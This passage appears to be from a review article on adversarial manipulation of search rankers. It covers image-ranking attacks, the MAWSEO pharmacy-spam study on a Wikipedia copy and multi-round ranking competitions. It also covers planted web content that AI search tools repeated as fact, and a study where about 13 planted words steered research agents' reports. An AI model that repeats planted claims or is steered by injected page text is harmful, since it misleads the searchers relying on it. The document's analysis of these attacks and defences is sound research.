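The closest published test on a commercial neural ranker comes from image search. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked JD SnapShop, a service that returns the 50 products most similar to a shopper's uploaded photo. They made changes to the photo that people would hardly notice, trying to rearrange the top products into a random order they had chosen in advance.

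SnapShop returned no scores and allowed each user 500 queries a day. The researchers used no surrogate and limited each attack to 100 queries. Their program made small random changes to the photo and used how the returned products were ordered each time to estimate which direction of change would help. They repeated the test on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search with larger changes. The table converts their results into the percentage of product pairs that ended in the requested order. Without an attack, the expected figure is 50 per cent.

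| Products to rearrange | JD SnapShop | Bing Visual Search |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| Top 10 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Top 25 | 52.0 | 50.1 |

The attack had a clear effect on five products and almost none on 25. The live tests had no random control. In the laboratory, with 1,000 queries on a set of product photos, the best random change put 60.8 per cent of pairs among the top five in the requested order, compared with 64.4 per cent for the method used in the live tests. Much of the live effect may therefore come from trying 100 versions and keeping a good one.

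These results show that outsiders can influence a commercial neural ranker despite short result lists and query limits. They provide little evidence about attacks on text rankers, because an attacker can change pixels gradually but not words. The attack also changes the query, not the ranked products, whereas a web publisher can edit a page but not other people's queries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a seller could post altered product photos for shoppers to use as queries, but they didn't test this.

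### Poisoned articles on a copy of Wikipedia

In *MAWSEO*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a text attack with a realistic motive, which was to advertise illegal online pharmacies in Wikipedia articles. To avoid harming readers, they built a local wiki with 123,171 Wikipedia articles and the same search and vandalism-detection extensions that Wikipedia uses.

MAWSEO takes existing paragraphs on medical subjects and inserts a pharmacy's name. For each article, it chooses a paragraph that should raise the article's rank, evade the vandalism detector, and fit both the article's topic and the neighbouring text. It predicts the rank with a surrogate of the search engine and the detector's output with a surrogate of the detector. The search engine's public interface reveals ranking scores, so this attacker has more information than someone attacking Google.

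The table gives results in per cent for articles sampled from the full result lists. The keyword version replaces the surrogate ranker with repeated query words, and the synonym version replaces it with PRADA's substitutions. The last column shows the share of edits that achieved all the aims.

| Method | Article rose | Edit escaped detector | All aims met |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWSEO | 68.4 | 91.5 | 30.3 |
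| Keyword version | 72.5 | 87.1 | 23.3 |
| Synonym version | 58.2 | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| HotFlip | 27.8 | 76.2 | 0.02 |
| Semantic collisions | 27.4 | 60.5 | 1.1 |
| PAT | 27.6 | 81.2 | 0.03 |

The test of topic and fit was strict. The minimum similarities were averages for ordinary Wikipedia articles, so many genuine paragraphs would fail too.

Most movements near the top were small, with articles ranked 2nd to 100th gaining 7.4 places on average. But 24.5 per cent of edited articles that started between 21st and 100th reached the first page of 20 results. The keyword version raised articles by a similar amount because Lin and colleagues repeated keywords until it matched the rank that MAWSEO had achieved. The comparison therefore shows that repeated keywords can raise an article as far as MAWSEO does, but that MAWSEO produces more suitable text.

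People rarely noticed the edits. In 128 assessments of articles containing MAWSEO's paragraphs, participants called the articles trustworthy 94 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for unaltered articles. In a separate test, 30 people with experience of reviewing Wikipedia edits accepted 62 per cent of MAWSEO's edits. A detector that looks for breaks in continuity between neighbouring paragraphs caught 95 per cent of the edits in the table's sample, but it also flagged 18 per cent of genuine paragraphs, which is far too many for a site where most edits are honest.

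MAWSEO is better evidence about hiding promotional text than about fooling neural rankers, because the search extension it attacked, CirrusSearch, relies mainly on matching words. Only the attacker's surrogate was neural. The study also left out the volunteers who might remove an edit days later.

### When everyone edits

Laboratory attacks usually leave the competing passages unchanged, whereas ranking competitions let several publishers edit at once. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such competitions, describes the usual procedure. Each publisher starts with a document for a query, edits it, sees the new ranking and the competing documents, and edits again in the next round.

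*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020), by Goren, Kurland, Tennenholtz and colleagues, used this format to test a program that edits documents to raise their rank without lowering their quality. Students wrote documents of up to 150 words and could earn bonus marks for ranking highly. In the first round, two students' documents competed with three that the researchers took from an earlier competition. After that, the program also competed, using the rankings from all previous rounds to choose its edits.

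Publishers in these competitions tend to copy whoever is winning. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), researchers have observed this among people, among programs and in mixed groups. Copying makes the documents more alike, so searchers have less variety even if each document is well written. It also limits how long a trick stays useful, because competitors can read the promoted page and copy what seems to work.

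*Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) extends the competitions to publishers who want to rank for several queries at once. It proves that these competitions may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of documents that every publisher would leave unchanged as long as the others did.

Suppose, for example, that two publishers compete on three queries and can each choose one of three texts. Text X scores 3, 2 and 1 on the queries, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. Y beats X on two queries, Z beats Y on two, and X beats Z on two. Whatever one publisher chooses, the other can switch to a text that wins two of the three queries, so the ranking never settles even though the ranker and the queries stay the same.

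A tester who edits one passage and ranks the list once measures only the effect of the first move in such a contest. To estimate how long an advantage lasts, they could let competitors respond over several rounds, with and without the attack. The existing competitions can't provide that estimate for a search engine because they involve a few short documents and students competing for marks. The 2020 competitions also used LambdaMART, a ranking method based on decision trees, so their results are better evidence of how publishers behave than of how neural rankers respond.

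### Planted content in AI-generated answers

The best-documented recent manipulations involve AI systems that search the web and write an answer. BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that doesn't exist. By his account, which SoylentNews reposted, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then repeated the claim.

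This was planted content and needed no attack on a ranking model. Germain's page was probably the best match for the question, so a ranker that returned it worked correctly. The systems failed by treating an unsupported claim as fact. A ranking attack, by contrast, makes a page outrank others that match the query better.

False pages are easy to plant on subjects with few reliable pages because they have little competition. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such subjects data voids. A test that Southern (2026) describes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* fits this explanation. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their attempts on other topics mostly failed.

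An attacker can also add text to a page that already ranks well. A preprint from Cornell Tech tested this on three open-source research agents, which run many related searches and write a report from the results. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, about 13 planted words on a frequently retrieved page put the attacker's chosen name into 38 to 51 per cent of reports. These rates count only sessions in which the agent retrieved the page. The researchers ran the tests in a simulation and didn't try to poison commercial agents such as ChatGPT Deep Research.

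A false answer can also arise without deliberate manipulation. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a search specialist describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news and reading about a Google update that had never happened. The answer's two sources were AI-generated posts on marketing blogs. Counting false answers would therefore overstate the number of attacks.

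### Two readings of the evidence

The case for treating ranking attacks as a serious new route for spam is strongest for rare queries. Navboost learns from past clicks, so it has little data on new queries, and BGR reports that about 15 per cent of Google searches in 2025 had never been made before. RankEmbedBERT helped most with rare queries, where the meaning of the text probably counts for more. An attacker who fools such a model doesn't need to buy links or repeat keywords. CRAFT's sentences read almost as naturally as the original passages, and participants in the Wikipedia study trusted articles with planted paragraphs. A reader or a keyword filter may therefore never notice the attack.

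Critics can reply that ordinary search optimisation already achieves most of this. In the laboratory, copying the query works better than most computed triggers, and publishers can imitate the top result without knowing anything about gradients. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* also cites evidence that language-model rankers favour text written by language models, so a publisher might gain from a routine rewrite. Links and clicks limit the effect of wording changes when a query has many good competing pages, and an attacker needs only a plain false page when it has almost none.

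On this second reading, computed edits matter only between these extremes, where an ordinary page would lose but wording can still decide the order. None of the field studies measures how many queries are in this range. A search company could measure this by adding edited pages to an offline copy of its full system and comparing them with the same pages rewritten by a competent copywriter.

None of the incidents above involved an edit computed against a text ranker. This supports the second reading only weakly, because a successful fluent edit looks like ordinary writing and outsiders can't see which part of a page raised its rank.

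### Spam policies and the people they protect

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. This definition depends on the purpose of an edit, so it covers a computed synonym swap as well as keyword stuffing. Google combines automated detection with human review and can lower a site in the results or remove it. Google (2024) also promises to notify site owners of penalties that follow a human review and lets them request reconsideration.

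On 15 May 2026, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing rules. Google enforced the policy with a spam update in June. The policy is harder to enforce than to write because an honest author and an attacker may both add the same sentence. When Germain asked about his test, Google replied that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free", but such a measurement can miss manipulated pages that nobody has recognised as spam.

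Searchers suffer the most serious harm when the promoted page sells illegal medicines or gives false health advice. Honest publishers lose visitors to pages that outrank theirs, and volunteers have to find and remove planted text. A forum could also lose rank because of a comment its owner didn't write, since penalties apply to sites.

The financial scale is uncertain. Lin and colleagues estimate that their edits could bring illegal pharmacies $110 million in 30 days, assuming that 1 per cent of 55 million views lead to a $200 purchase. But the same articles would have had 39 million views without any rise in rank, so by the same formula the promotion accounts for only about $32 million. Even this is probably too high, because Wikipedia's view counts include people who reach an article without using its search.

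### Publishing attack code

Public code lets other researchers check an attack's results, as Bigdeli and colleagues did with PAT. It also lets operators test their own rankers against working attacks.

The main objection to publishing attacks is that it also helps spammers. A search operator can't simply patch the weakness like a software bug, because edits that transfer between rankers may keep working after retraining. Lin and colleagues told the Wikimedia Foundation about their attack before publication. Wikipedia's moderators thanked them but replied that no tool can stop every bad edit. Lin and colleagues share their code only on request, whereas Zhou and colleagues published theirs.

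The risk of releasing attack code depends on what it adds to methods spammers already have. A program that computes awkward triggers on a public ranker adds little, since copying the query is easier and usually works better. A trained model that writes fluent promotional sentences for any page saves an attacker much more work. Researchers could publish the code for computing and scoring edits, along with every passage's rank, and give the trained model only to people who test rankers. Others could then check most of the results, although anyone with enough computing power could still train a similar model.
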